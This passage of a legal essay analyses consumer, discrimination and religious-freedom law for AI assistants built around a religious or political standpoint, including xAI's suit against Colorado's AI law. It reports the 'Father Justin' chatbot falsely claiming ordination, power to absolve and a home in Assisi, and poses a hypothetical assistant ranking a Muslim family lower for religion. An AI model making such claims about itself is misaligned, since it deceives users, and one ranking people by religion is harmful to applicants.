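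Under the directive, breaking a code of conduct can also be misleading if the trader has said it is bound by the code and the commitment is firm and verifiable rather than aspirational. This rule may not cover a company's private rulebook, such as OpenAI's *Model Spec*. Still, it distinguishes a pledge about system messages from a slogan about seeking truth more clearly than the American law of puffery does.

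The directive binds only traders, but some bodies with a public purpose qualify. In *BKK Mobil Oil* (2013), the EU's Court of Justice applied it to a public health insurance fund that had misled its members. A church that sells subscriptions to its assistant could therefore be a trader, while a political party that gives its assistant away to win votes probably is not. In the United States, the FTC would have trouble establishing jurisdiction over the church.

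Britain kept much the same rules after leaving the EU and rewrote them in the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024, which still bans misleading statements and omissions. The main change is that, since April 2025, the Competition and Markets Authority has been able to decide for itself that a company broke the rules and fine it up to 10% of its worldwide turnover. The FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first violation of Section 5, so a vendor that secretly slants the same assistant in both countries faces more financial risk from the British regulator.

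## Discrimination against customers, employees and third parties

Consumer law protects customers whom a vendor has misled, but discrimination law applies even when the vendor is honest. In many places, a vendor that announces it will not serve Muslims breaks the law. Several uses of a customized assistant might be called discrimination, and the law treats them very differently from one another.

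1. Refusing a customer because of belief: the vendor of the church assistant turns away a Muslim family that wants a subscription.
2. Refusing a message: the vendor sells to anybody but declines to build an assistant that teaches Islam.
3. Giving worse answers: an assistant helps Jewish users less carefully, or misdescribes Judaism to everybody.
4. Deciding about people: an employer, landlord or lender uses a customized assistant to choose among applicants.
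5. Requiring staff to use an assistant whose standpoint some of them reject.

Legislators wrote discrimination law mainly with rejected customers, applicants and employees in mind.

### Where the law covers religion and where it covers politics

The main US federal anti-discrimination statutes prohibit discrimination based on religion. Title II of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 covers hotels, restaurants and places of entertainment, and Title VII covers employers with at least 15 employees. The Fair Housing Act covers landlords and sellers, and the Equal Credit Opportunity Act covers lenders. None of these statutes covers political opinion, so federal law generally lets a private company fire an employee for their political views but not for their religion.

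Some states and cities go further. California's Unruh Civil Rights Act covers all business establishments and lists religion, but not politics, as a protected trait. California courts have extended the list to some similar personal traits but have not settled whether political affiliation is one of them. California employees have clearer protection because the state's Labor Code forbids employers to control their political activities. Washington, D.C. protects political affiliation, which it defines as belonging to or endorsing a political party, so a libertarian without a party might not be protected. Seattle protects "political ideology", a much wider term that includes beliefs about government that no party shares.

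In the European Union, Directive 2000/78 bans discrimination based on religion or belief, but only in employment and vocational training. In *WABE* (2021), the EU's Court of Justice distinguished "religion or belief" from political opinion. Article 21 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights lists political opinion, but the Charter binds EU institutions, and member states when they apply EU law. Whether a vendor may turn away customers over their politics is therefore mostly a matter for national law. In 2012, Germany's Federal Court of Justice let a hotel bar the leader of a far-right party because of his politics, though the hotel had to honor a booking it had already confirmed.

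Britain's Equality Act 2010 covers customers as well as employees, and it protects philosophical beliefs alongside religious ones. The test for philosophical beliefs comes from *Grainger v. Nicholson* (2009), in which a property company's former head of sustainability said he had lost his job over his belief in man-made climate change. The Employment Appeal Tribunal held that such a belief could qualify if it met five conditions. The person must genuinely hold it. It must be a belief rather than an opinion based on the information now available. It must concern a weighty and substantial aspect of human life and behavior. It must be cogent, serious, cohesive and important. Finally, it must be worthy of respect in a democratic society and compatible with human dignity and other people's fundamental rights. The tribunal thought that socialism or free-market capitalism might qualify as a philosophical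 belief, but that support for a party alone probably would not.

| Law | Religion | Politics |
|---|---|---|
| US federal statutes | Jobs, housing, credit, listed public places | Not covered |
| California | Customers and employees | Employees' political activity; unsettled for customers |
| Washington, D.C. | Customers and employees | Party affiliation |
| Seattle | Customers and employees | Political ideology |
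| EU Directive 2000/78 | Employment only | Not covered |
| Great Britain | Customers and employees | Only beliefs that pass the *Grainger* test |

### Refusing a customer or refusing a message

Title II requires public accommodations to serve the public without discriminating, but the businesses it lists are all physical places. In *Noah v. AOL Time Warner* (2003), a Muslim user sued AOL over anti-Muslim abuse in its chat rooms, and a federal court in Virginia dismissed the claim partly because a chat room is not a "place" under the statute. Title II therefore probably would not stop a vendor from refusing to sell an online assistant to Muslims.

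State and local laws reach further. In *White v. Square* (2019), California's supreme court held that a bankruptcy lawyer had standing to sue an online payment company whose terms excluded bankruptcy lawyers, even though he had never signed up. In 2020, a federal appeals court rejected a conservative group's claim that Google and other platforms had discriminated by political affiliation, because Washington, D.C.'s law covered only physical places. The city's council extended the law in 2022 to businesses with no physical location in the District, so the same claim might no longer fail on that ground.

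Even where an anti-discrimination law applies, a vendor may refuse some work. Lorie Smith, a Colorado web designer, wanted to make wedding websites, but not for same-sex weddings. In *303 Creative v. Elenis* (2023), the Supreme Court held 6–3 that Colorado could not use its Anti-Discrimination Act to make Smith create expression she disagreed with. Her case was much stronger because both sides had agreed that the websites would be original, customized and expressive, and that she would gladly serve gay clients who wanted other things. The Court did not decide which other products count as expressive.

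A vendor that writes a system prompt and selects texts for each church closely resembles the website designer in *303 Creative*. It can probably decline to build an assistant that teaches Islam, whoever asks for one. It cannot rely on *303 Creative* to refuse to sell its finished Lutheran assistant to a Muslim family, because the sale would not require it to create anything new. Britain's Supreme Court made a similar distinction in *Lee v. Ashers Baking* (2018), where a Northern Irish bakery had refused to ice "Support Gay Marriage" on a cake. The court found no discrimination against the customer, because the bakers would have refused that slogan to anyone.

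When a vendor refuses to build a Muslim assistant, it can be hard to tell whether it objects to the product or to the customer, because most people who want such an assistant are Muslims. If the vendor would build the same product for a different customer, such as a university's department of religion, then it objects to the customer it refused.

If the adjustable assistant lets users describe a standpoint in their own words instead of picking one from a menu, the software might accept "Catholic" but block "Muslim". Muslim users would then get less for the same subscription. *303 Creative* would be a weaker defense in that case, since the vendor writes hardly anything.

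### Worse answers

If Emily and Fatima ask an assistant for help with the same complaint to a bank, and Fatima gets a shorter and more suspicious reply, she has received unequal service. Testers can look for this by sending identical requests under different names, much as they use mirrored prompts to look for political slant. A legal claim is harder to prove, because under the Unruh Act a customer alleging religious discrimination generally has to show that the business meant to discriminate. A bias that the model picked up from its training data is usually not enough.

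An assistant does not generally discriminate by expressing a view about a group. A church assistant that tells every user Islam is mistaken, for example, is only stating doctrine. The main exception is the workplace, where an employer that required employees to use an assistant that kept insulting Muslims could face a harassment claim under Title VII if the abuse was severe or pervasive.

### Employees who object to an assistant

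Title VII also requires employers to accommodate employees' religious practices unless doing so causes "undue hardship". For decades many lower courts excused employers from any accommodation that imposed more than a trivial burden. The Supreme Court rejected that reading in *Groff v. DeJoy* (2023), a case about an evangelical mail carrier who would not work on Sundays. An employer must now show that the burden would be substantial in the overall context of its business. Co-workers' hostility to a religion, or to accommodating it, does not count as undue hardship.

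An engineering company might make employees start each shift with a devotion from the church assistant. In *EEOC v. Townley* (1988), a federal appeals court held that a manufacturer had to excuse an atheist from compulsory devotional services, and excusing someone from an app would usually burden the employer even less. Similarly, if a Chinese company's American branch required staff to use a state-values assistant that calls Falun Gong an evil cult, a Falun Gong practitioner could ask for another tool. The company would have a better case for refusing if the job were mostly checking that assistant's answers.

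An employee's objection must be religious to support a claim under Title VII, so someone who objects only to the party assistant's views on taxes has no claim, though state or local law may help. Connecticut forbids employers to punish workers who refuse to listen to the employer's political or religious opinions, and that law might cover a mandatory assistant that delivers those opinions. Washington, D.C. lets political organizations prefer employees who share their political views, so a party there could probably require its campaign staff to use its assistant. Churches and other religious employers can claim separate exemptions.

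European law imposes no general duty on employers to accommodate religion. An employee would instead argue indirect discrimination, meaning that a rule applied to everyone puts people of a certain belief at a particular disadvantage. The employer must then show that the rule pursues a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means.

### xAI's challenge to Colorado's first AI law

Colorado's Senate Bill 24-205 is the subject of the biggest fight over whether discrimination law interferes with an assistant's values. Governor Jared Polis signed it in May 2024 but objected that it regulated the results of AI use regardless of intent. The legislature later postponed its start to June 30, 2026.

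The law covered "high-risk" systems, meaning those that made, or were a substantial factor in making, important decisions about people in areas such as jobs, housing, loans and health care. Developers and deployers had to use reasonable care to protect people from "algorithmic discrimination", which the legislature defined as unlawful differential treatment or impact that disfavors people because of a protected characteristic. Because the definition includes impact, a rule that treats everybody alike can still count as discrimination if it excludes one group far more often than another. The definition left out the use of AI to widen an applicant pool in order to "increase diversity or redress historical discrimination".

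xAI sued Colorado's attorney general, Philip Weiser, on April 9, 2026. xAI's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) describes every choice in developing Grok as an expressive act. The company argued that the law would make it give up a "maximally truth-seeking" design and promote Colorado's views on fairness, and it relied on *303 Creative* for the rule that a state may not compel such speech. It also objected to having to publish how it manages the risk of discrimination. Its other claims were that the law was vague, regulated business outside Colorado and violated equal protection.

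The Justice Department joined the case on April 24 with a narrower complaint based entirely on equal protection. Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s ‘Algorithmic Discrimination’ Law* (2026) summarizes its two counts. In the first, the department argues that liability for statistical disparities pushes companies to adjust their systems by race, sex or religion, which in hiring or admissions means discriminating against other people. In the second, it argues that the diversity exemption authorizes intentional discrimination. A Justice Department official said that laws like Colorado's "force AI models to produce false results or promote ideological bias".

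Three days later, the court put the case on hold with the agreement of xAI and Colorado. The order, reproduced in Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser*, forbids Weiser to begin any enforcement or investigation over violations that occur up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's planned request for a preliminary injunction. It also covers any replacement law passed in the same legislative session, and its wording is not limited to violations by xAI. The judge did not rule on the constitutional claims.

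### Whether a duty not to discriminate imposes a viewpoint

xAI has a reasonable point about general-purpose models. The same model may write essays on affirmative action and rank job applicants, so retraining it to even out the rankings could also change the essays. One method the company mentions is to balance training sentences such as "he worked as an engineer" with the same sentence about a woman. The law's scope was wide, too. xAI gives the example of judges who use AI to list clerkship applicants' names, law schools and grades. The resulting spreadsheet could count as a basis for hiring although it recommends nobody.

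But xAI overstates in its complaint how much of Grok would have to change. It says every way of complying would alter the training data, the model's architecture or its fine-tuning, yet it also cites researchers who propose changing only the system prompt. A separate prompt for tenant screening would not change the public chatbot's opinions. Grok's consumer terms already prohibit automated decisions about housing, jobs and credit. The terms for business customers do not expressly prohibit them, and most of xAI's compliance work would have been for those customers.

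Older case law also favors Colorado. In *Pittsburgh Press v. Human Relations Commission* (1973), the Supreme Court upheld an order that stopped a newspaper from sorting most job advertisements into "male" and "female" columns. The sorting was in some sense an editorial choice, but it assisted illegal hiring, and the newspaper remained free to attack the ordinance behind the order in its editorials. Likewise, an assistant could have argued against affirmative action without violating SB 24-205. The law's diversity exemption, which xAI calls "textbook viewpoint discrimination", concerned what companies do with applicant pools, not what an assistant says about them.

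Like the ACLU, the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law (2026) denies that fairness and accuracy conflict. Its objection to the FTC's preemption theory argues that bias itself makes outputs inaccurate. Its example is a tenant-screening system that approves white applicants and rejects Black applicants in a similar position. Fixing that system makes it more accurate and does not seem to impose any viewpoint.

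An accurate ranking can also produce a disparity. Suppose 100 people from each of two religious groups apply for 50 apartments, and the software ranks them by income. One group has higher incomes and gets 30 apartments, while the other gets 20. If income predicts who will pay the rent, this ranking may be accurate. Requiring 25 apartments for each group would deny five applicants an apartment because of their religion. The Justice Department's argument is most persuasive in a case like this. However, SB 24-205 required reasonable care rather than equal numbers, and a landlord can usually defend an unequal result by showing a good business reason for the criterion. A company could also drop a criterion that excludes one group and predicts little, without looking at anybody's religion.

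A duty to avoid unequal impact rests on a disputed idea of fairness, but so do minimum wage laws, which courts do not treat as compelled speech. The federal equal protection claim therefore seems more serious than xAI's viewpoint claim, at least against the diversity exemption, because the Supreme Court has become very skeptical of racial preferences.

xAI's objection to the disclosures may also have been stronger than its objection to the duty of care. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made social networks report how they define and handle categories such as hate speech. A public statement on "algorithmic discrimination", as Colorado defined it, raises a similar concern.

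### Colorado's replacement law

Colorado changed the law before any court could answer these questions. Polis signed Senate Bill 26-189 on May 14, 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). The new law removes the duty of care, the impact assessments and every reference to algorithmic discrimination. Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* (2026) notes that this leaves discrimination to existing law.

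The remaining requirements mostly concern notice and review. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) applies from January 1, 2027 to technology that "materially influences" a decision about a person in areas such as employment, lending and residential leases, meaning that its output is more than a minor factor and affects the outcome. Deployers must tell people that they use such technology. If a decision goes against someone, the deployer must explain the technology's role within 30 days, and must offer human review where commercially reasonable. The reviewer must have authority to change the decision and may not simply defer to the software.

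The attorney general has to adopt detailed rules before the law takes effect. The office filed a first draft on August 11 (Colorado Attorney General, *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*). That draft extended duties to "midstream developers" (Byte Back, 2026), which could affect vendors that adapt another company's model. A revised draft followed on October 6. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) asked for a delay of at least twelve months. The attorney general's office had offered only to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations", and Crenshaw points out that this promise is not binding. EPIC testified in favor of stronger rules at the public hearing on October 26. The office does not appear to have issued a final version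 by early December.

xAI's lawsuit is still open. Its request for an injunction is due within 28 days after the state finally adopts the rules, and the docket showed no ruling on the merits by November 16. EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) suggests that the new law may have made some or all of the claims moot. That seems right for the attack on the duty of care, which no longer exists. xAI could still amend its complaint to challenge the new notices as compelled speech, but a notice that a landlord used software is much less political than a statement about fairness. Until the court rules or lifts its order, Weiser cannot enforce even the replacement law.

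### Texas and political viewpoint

Texas's Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 1, 2026, is narrower. It forbids anyone to develop or deploy AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully against a protected class, and an unequal impact is not enough by itself to prove that intent. The protected classes are those covered by existing civil rights law, and the Act lists religion among them but not politics.

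An earlier version of the bill banned political viewpoint discrimination, but legislators removed the ban before passage. The final act does prohibit AI built with the sole intent of impairing rights under the US Constitution. That provision would rarely help a conservative who finds an assistant too liberal, since the First Amendment binds only government.

No state appears to have enacted a general ban on political slant in private assistants in 2026, though a bill on another subject could contain a narrower provision. States have already acted on political discrimination in banking. Florida, for instance, forbids banks to deny services because of a customer's political opinions, and that rule would still apply if a bank let a slanted assistant make the decision.

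### A landlord who screens tenants with the church assistant

Suppose a Lutheran landlord in Denver owns 40 apartments. In February 2027 the landlord pastes ten applications into the church assistant and asks which families would make the best tenants. The assistant ranks a Lutheran family first and a Muslim family with the same income and equally good references ninth. It writes that the Muslim family "may not fit a Christian home". The landlord rents to the Lutheran family.

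The Fair Housing Act forbids refusing to rent to people because of their religion. The landlord made the decision and cannot blame the software, and the assistant's remark is strong evidence that religion was the reason. The case might be less clear if the assistant had given no reason, but the family could then argue that the screening method had an unjustified unequal impact, a theory the Supreme Court accepted for housing in 2015. In April 2025 President Trump told federal agencies to give such cases low priority, but the family could still sue the landlord itself.

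The vendor's liability depends mainly on what it sold the assistant for. In 2023 a federal court in Massachusetts let a Fair Housing Act claim go forward against SafeRent, which had designed its scores for landlords to use in screening tenants. A vendor that sells an assistant to answer questions about baptism has a far better defense if a landlord uses it to screen tenants, unless the vendor also advertised it as a way to "find tenants who share your values".

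Colorado's new law takes the same approach. In a state discrimination case, a court must divide fault between the developer and the deployer. Under the law's fault rules, a developer is not liable for a use it never intended, advertised or configured. The vendor would count as a developer if it had adapted the assistant for screening. A contract that made the landlord pay for the vendor's own discrimination would then be void.

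The law exempts chatbots that give consumers information, but this exception probably would not help the landlord. It applies only if nobody intends the chatbot for such decisions and an acceptable use policy forbids them. Here the landlord plainly intended that use. Another exception covers tools that only summarize information for human review. The landlord could perhaps have relied on that one by asking for a summary of each application instead of a ranking.

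So the landlord should have posted a notice beforehand and, after the rejection, explained the assistant's role to the Muslim family and offered a review. Only the attorney general can enforce these duties, and not while the court's order is in effect. A parish that rented out apartments would have the same duties, because Colorado's law covers non-profits and organizations of any size (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*). California's rules start on the same day, but they apply only when software substantially replaces human judgment, and they exclude most small businesses.

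If the assistant had rated the family lower for being socialists instead, neither the Fair Housing Act nor Colorado's housing discrimination law would have protected them. In Seattle, they could have filed a complaint under the city's housing code.

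## Religious freedom and its limits

A parish that rents out apartments in Colorado has to follow the state's AI rules like any other landlord, unless it can show that the rules violate its religious freedom. It would rely on the First Amendment's Free Exercise Clause, which stops the government from prohibiting religious practice. The same amendment's Establishment Clause stops the government from setting up or imposing a religion.

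Three kinds of claimants might invoke these rights over a customized assistant. A church that builds or adopts one may want the state to keep out of its teaching. A company that sells assistants to believers may want the same freedom, even though it is a commercial business. A pupil, prisoner or patient may object to an assistant that a public institution makes them use.

### General laws and their exceptions

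The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Employment Division v. Smith* (1990). A drug rehabilitation organization had fired Alfred Smith and Galen Black for taking peyote, a hallucinogenic cactus, at a ceremony of the Native American Church. Oregon refused them unemployment benefits because they had lost their jobs through work-related misconduct. The state's criminal law also banned peyote, with no exception for religious use, and the central question became whether that ban could apply to them. The Court sided with Oregon and held that believers must obey a neutral law that applies to everybody, even if it forbids something their religion requires.

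Under *Smith*, a state that requires all chatbots to identify themselves as software can enforce that rule against one that teaches the catechism, but it could not impose the rule on religious chatbots alone. The Court also said that no government may punish people for expressing religious doctrines the government believes to be false.

Believers had won some earlier cases by combining free exercise with another right, often free speech, and the Court left those decisions standing. The vendor of the church assistant could claim both rights, since its product exists to explain doctrine. Lower courts disagree about whether combining the rights strengthens a case, so the vendor would probably have to win on free speech alone.

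*Smith* does not protect laws that let officials decide case by case whom to exempt. As the Congressional Research Service's *Fulton v. Philadelphia* (2021) explains, Philadelphia stopped referring foster children to a Catholic agency that would not follow the city's ban on sexual-orientation discrimination. The city's contract allowed a commissioner to grant exceptions at will. The commissioner had never granted one, but the Supreme Court held that the power to do so made the policy not generally applicable. Philadelphia therefore had to pass strict scrutiny, which meant showing a compelling reason to deny this agency an exception, and it could not. In *Tandon v. Newsom*, decided the same year, the Court added that a law is not generally applicable if it treats any comparable secular activity better than religious exercise.

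If a state required a human to review every chatbot conversation about self-harm but let an official waive the duty for "good cause", a church could cite *Fulton* and make the state justify refusing it a waiver. If the statute instead exempted university tutoring bots, the church could cite *Tandon*, and the court would ask whether tutoring bots pose the same danger. The state might well win either case, because preventing suicide is clearly a compelling interest, but it would need evidence about religious assistants rather than a general appeal to safety.

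The Supreme Court is considering how many exceptions a general law can have. Colorado pays for children to attend preschools their parents choose, provided the preschools give every family an equal opportunity to enroll. The Archdiocese of Denver objects to admitting the children of same-sex couples on equal terms, and points out that other preschools may give priority to children with disabilities or from poor families. When the Court agreed to hear *St. Mary Catholic Parish v. Roy* (2026), it declined to consider overruling *Smith*. The Free Speech Center's *Supreme Court hears challenge to Catholic preschools' exclusion from Colo.-funded program* (2026) reports that at the argument on November 3, Justice Kavanaugh asked why Colorado had provoked the dispute when every family could find a school that suited it. The state's lawyer answered that preschools are not interchangeable for parents.

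A broad victory for the preschools would help anyone who challenges an AI law with many exceptions. Colorado's AI law exempts some consumer chatbots and tools that only summarize information, so a parish landlord could argue that the law is not a general one. Colorado would reply that it exempted those tools because they do not normally decide who gets an apartment.

Public Discourse (2025) objects to privacy laws that require organizations to get people's consent before processing data about their religious beliefs. A church that wants to email a visitor about its other ministries may need consent that a gardening club would not. The burden does fall mainly on religious groups, but courts would probably call these laws neutral because legislators generally adopted them to protect believers and applied them to health data as well.

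Businesses can also bring free exercise claims, but they face the same obstacle. Holland & Knight (2026) describe a federal appeals court's ruling against Olympus Spa, a Korean health spa whose "biological women only" entrance policy violated Washington State's discrimination law. The court rejected the spa's claim because it treated the law as neutral and generally applicable. A vendor whose owners refused on religious grounds to sell the finished church assistant to Muslims would face much the same reasoning.

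### Whether the Religious Freedom Restoration Act covers a software vendor

Congress disagreed with *Smith* and passed the *Religious Freedom Restoration Act of 1993* (RFRA). RFRA bars the government from substantially burdening a person's religious exercise, even through a general rule, unless applying the burden to that person is the least restrictive means of furthering a compelling government interest. Since *City of Boerne v. Flores* (1997), the Act has bound only the federal government. More than half of the states have passed their own versions, but Colorado and California have not.

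In *Burwell v. Hobby Lobby*, business owners objected on religious grounds to paying for some contraceptives in their employees' health insurance. The U.S. Supreme Court (2014) held that the Act covers closely held for-profit corporations like theirs. A small vendor owned by one Lutheran family fits that description. Gloo might not, because it sold shares to the public in November 2025, and the Court did not decide whether companies with public shareholders qualify.

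A vendor must also show that the government has burdened its religious exercise. A family that builds one Lutheran assistant as a ministry can show this more easily than a company that sells evangelical, Catholic and mainline Protestant settings to any customer. The company could still say that serving all churches is its calling.

If the FTC ordered the family to add secular views of marriage to its assistant's answers, the family would have a strong RFRA defense. It would have almost no such defense if the FTC ordered it to stop advertising a review by pastors that never took place. RFRA would also offer little protection in most private lawsuits, because several appeals courts have held that it applies only when the government is a party.

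### Church autonomy

Church autonomy also protects religious bodies, whether or not a law is general. Under this rule, government may not interfere in their decisions about faith, doctrine and internal government. In *Hosanna-Tabor v. EEOC* (2012), a Lutheran school in Michigan had fired Cheryl Perich, a teacher with narcolepsy, after she threatened legal action. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected her disability discrimination claim because she was a minister of the church, and a church must be free to choose its ministers. The Court held in 2020 that an employee's work in teaching the faith matters more than a clerical title.

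A church could use this rule if it dismissed the theologian who writes and corrects its assistant's answers. Its case would be much weaker if it dismissed the engineer who keeps the servers running. The broader principle also means that no court could order a parish to keep an assistant it now considered heretical, or to restore deleted answers about ordaining women.

A software vendor probably can't claim church autonomy for itself. The doctrine protects religious institutions, and although courts have extended it to some religious schools and hospitals, a company that sells subscriptions for profit is very different. The vendor does benefit indirectly when a lawsuit against it would make a court second-guess its customer's teaching. Such lawsuits may become more common as churches depend more on software. According to the Religious Freedom Institute's *Emerging Tech and Religious Freedom*,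 some religious organizations have made central to their mission technologies such as faith chatbots and digital clones of their leaders.

### Judges and doctrine

American courts do not decide what a religion teaches or whether its teachings are true. In *United States v. Ballard* (1944), prosecutors charged the leaders of a religious movement with mail fraud for claiming powers to heal the sick. The Supreme Court held that the jury could not consider whether the claims were true. It let stand the trial judge's approach of asking jurors only whether the leaders honestly believed them.

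A recent Arizona Supreme Court case shows how far the rule can go. Arizona law excuses clergy from reporting child abuse they learn about in confession if they determine that silence is "reasonable and necessary" within their religion. Abuse victims sued the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints and some of its clergy for failing to report. The court held in July that judges and juries may not examine how clergy applied their doctrine to that decision, or whom a church counts as clergy, unless there is fraud or collusion for secular purposes (Friedman, 2026, *Arizona Supreme Court Interprets Clergy Exemption from Mandatory Reporting of Child Abuse*).

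The rule blocks private lawsuits as well as FTC cases. A Lutheran who sues because the church assistant misstated the doctrine of grace will almost certainly lose, whether the defendant is the parish or the vendor. But the same person could sue the vendor if it charged for a canceled subscription, leaked private messages, or never hired the human reviewer it had promised.

Kosher food law suggests one way a state could regulate religious labels on AI assistants without defining the religion. In 2002, a federal appeals court struck down New York's definition of kosher food, which was based on Orthodox Jewish requirements, because it endorsed one view of Jewish law. New York then required sellers to disclose who had certified their food as kosher, and the same court upheld that rule in 2012. By analogy, a state could probably require the vendor of a "Lutheran" assistant to name the body that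 approved it, but could not decide what makes an assistant Lutheran.

Churches can write contracts with AI vendors that courts can apply without interpreting doctrine. If a parish's contract requires the assistant to be "faithful to Lutheran teaching", a court may refuse to interpret the phrase. If the contract instead gives the vendor five days to correct any answer the bishop rejects, the court only needs to know what the bishop wrote and when the vendor acted.

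### Spiritual counseling after *Nally*

The best-known case on bad spiritual advice is the California Supreme Court's *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988). Kenneth Nally, a 24-year-old member of a large Protestant church, killed himself in 1979 after talking to several of its pastors about his troubles. His parents sued for "clergyman malpractice", arguing that the pastors should have referred him to psychiatrists.

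The court ruled that the pastors had no such duty. The connection between their counseling and the death was weak, since Nally had seen five physicians and a psychiatrist in his last weeks and his parents had turned down advice to have him hospitalized. The judges also worried that the threat of lawsuits would discourage people from giving free or religious counseling. They decided the case on ordinary negligence law, but added that a duty of care for pastoral counselors would be "quite possibly unconstitutional" because it would be tied to each denomination's beliefs.

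A parish that offers the church assistant to its members free of charge could rely on much of this. The vendor would have more trouble, because the court stressed that it was dealing with voluntary, noncommercial relationships, and a monthly subscription is neither unpaid nor pastoral in the usual sense. The promises made to users matter as well. In a separate opinion in *Nally*, Justice Kaufman read the majority as suggesting that counselors who claim to be competent to treat suicidal people do owe them a duty of care, and thought that these pastors had made such claims. A vendor that advertises "biblical answers to depression" should worry about that suggestion, even in a state that follows *Nally*. (Claims for physical harm against AI companies raise wider problems of their own.)

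### Assistants that pose as priests

In April 2024 the American group Catholic Answers launched "Father Justin", an animated AI priest that answered questions about Catholicism. The group had tested the character for six months, according to Church Times' *Avatar priest ‘unfrocked’ after online blunders* (2024). America (2024) reported that a professor got Father Justin to claim that a living bishop had ordained it and that it could hear her confession, absolve her and officiate at her wedding. The character also told Noor Al-Sibai of Futurism that it lived in Assisi and was "as real as the faith we share". Catholic Answers removed the priestly title within days.

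In the second half of 2024, a Catholic chapel in Lucerne put an AI Jesus in its confessional booth as an experiment and told visitors that it was not offering confession. One "Jesus Christ" character on Character.AI has had more than 13 million conversations, though few users can believe they are talking to Jesus. Fraud is a more serious problem. In November 2025, the American priest Mike Schmitz, who has a large online audience, warned followers about AI-made videos that imitated his face and voice.

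State laws against AI systems posing as licensed professionals mostly do not cover systems that pose as clergy, because priests and imams need no state license. California's AB 489, in force since January 2026, forbids AI products to suggest that a licensed health professional is giving the advice. Illinois banned AI therapy in 2025 but exempted religious counseling. It defined this as counseling by clergy and other religious leaders, so the exemption would not automatically cover a vendor's software. A few states license pastoral counselors, and a chatbot that claimed to be licensed there might break the law.

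An older Alabama statute makes it a misdemeanor to fraudulently pretend to be a member of the clergy by dressing as one in a public place. Father Justin wore a clerical collar, but it is hard to see how a prosecutor would apply the other elements of the offense to an animated character.

A state that wanted to regulate AI clergy would do better to focus on factual questions, such as whether a user is talking to a human being, than on doctrinal ones, such as whether an ordination is valid. California already requires operators of companion chatbots to disclose that the chatbot is AI if a reasonable person could be misled into thinking it is human. If Father Justin counted as a companion chatbot, its claim to live in Assisi would be a problem under that law because it implies that Father Justin is a person.

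### Confessing to software

Most people who confess to a pastor can keep the pastor from testifying about it. This right, the clergy-penitent privilege, comes from state statutes that vary in detail. In the Arizona Supreme Court's *Mario Rodriguez-Ramirez v. State of Arizona* (2026), a pastor accused of abusing a child tried to suppress a recording in which he had admitted misconduct to his co-pastor. The court set out four requirements:

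1. The speaker confessed a fault in order to seek absolution, consolation or guidance.
2. The listener was clergy recognized under the church's own rules.
3. The speaker reasonably believed that the listener was acting as a spiritual leader.
4. The confession followed the church's rules, customs or practices.

The pastor did not meet the first requirement, because the two men had mostly discussed his reputation and how to avoid the police. A parishioner who types a sincere confession into a church's AI assistant would easily meet that requirement but probably not the second, because hardly any church recognizes software as clergy.

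Samuel Dick argues in *Virtual Confessions* (2024) that the privilege could protect such conversations if a church formally endorses the assistant for a role that clergy traditionally fill. The July ruling in Arizona gives this some support, because it leaves the choice of clergy to the church. But under the August ruling, courts must read privileges narrowly, and Arizona's statute protects a "clergyman or priest" from questioning as a witness. A court is therefore unlikely to extend that wording to a company's server logs.

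Lawyers have had a similar argument about attorney-client privilege. Roth and Wexler (2026) describe *Heppner*, in which a federal judge refused to protect a defendant's conversations with Claude because Claude is not an attorney. Commentators are divided, and some say that a chatbot is a tool like a notepad, so using one would not destroy confidentiality. Ballard Spahr (2026) contrasts *Heppner* with a Michigan ruling that protected an unrepresented plaintiff's chatbot material, but that court applied a rule about preparing for litigation, which has no religious counterpart. The comparison with lawyers is also imperfect because the state decides who may practice law, whereas hearing confession requires the church's permission.

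The notepad argument would help most when a parishioner uses the assistant to write a message that a pastor then reads, but even then it might not work. Church Law & Tax's *How Clergy-Penitent Privilege Applies to Email and Digital Conversations* notes that courts and legislatures have not settled whether the privilege covers email, and that in most states people can lose it by disclosing the confession to someone other than the minister. Someone who confesses in church and later pastes the conversation into an assistant therefore risks losing the privilege.

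### What religious authorities have said

A church's rules about its assistant matter in court because judges defer to them on who counts as clergy and what counts as confession. Few religious bodies seem eager to let software serve as clergy or hear confession. In an interview published in September 2025, Pope Leo XIV said he had refused permission for an AI version of himself that would have offered website visitors a personal audience with the pope. Egypt's official authority on Islamic rulings, Dar al-Ifta, held an international conference on muftis and AI in August 2025 and took the position that AI may assist a mufti but not replace one.

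Gerrit Gong, an apostle of the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints, warned at a summit in Athens in May 2026 that AI is "centralizing power". He was talking about AI in general, but Public Square Magazine's *The Case for Faith Based AI Governance* (2026) applies his warning to chatbots, arguing that a few engineers are shaping the answers people get to religious questions. This complaint applies to general assistants at least as much as to customized ones, and it is one reason churches commission their own.

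*Freedom of Religion or Belief (FoRB) in the AI age* (Grim, 2026) summarizes a memo that a network of more than 130 Jewish, Christian, Muslim, Hindu and Buddhist experts sent to the Justice Department's Religious Liberty Commission in March 2026. The memo treats AI as a matter of religious freedom as well as technology. Because the network's members are experts rather than religious authorities, a court would have no reason to defer to them on what any of the five religions teaches.

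### Schools, prisons and hospitals

The Establishment Clause limits what public institutions can do with a religious assistant. For decades, courts asked whether a government practice had a secular purpose and whether it advanced or endorsed religion. The Supreme Court abandoned that test in *Kennedy v. Bremerton School District* (2022). A public high school had disciplined Kennedy, a football coach, for praying on the field after games. The Court treated the prayers as private speech and ruled for Kennedy. It told judges to interpret the clause in light of historical practices and understandings.

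*Kennedy* makes it easier for a public employee to use the church assistant personally, as when a teacher reads its devotions at lunch. It does not let the school require pupils to use the assistant, because the Court still forbids religious coercion, and a school that selects an assistant for its classrooms can hardly call the assistant's answers a teacher's private speech.

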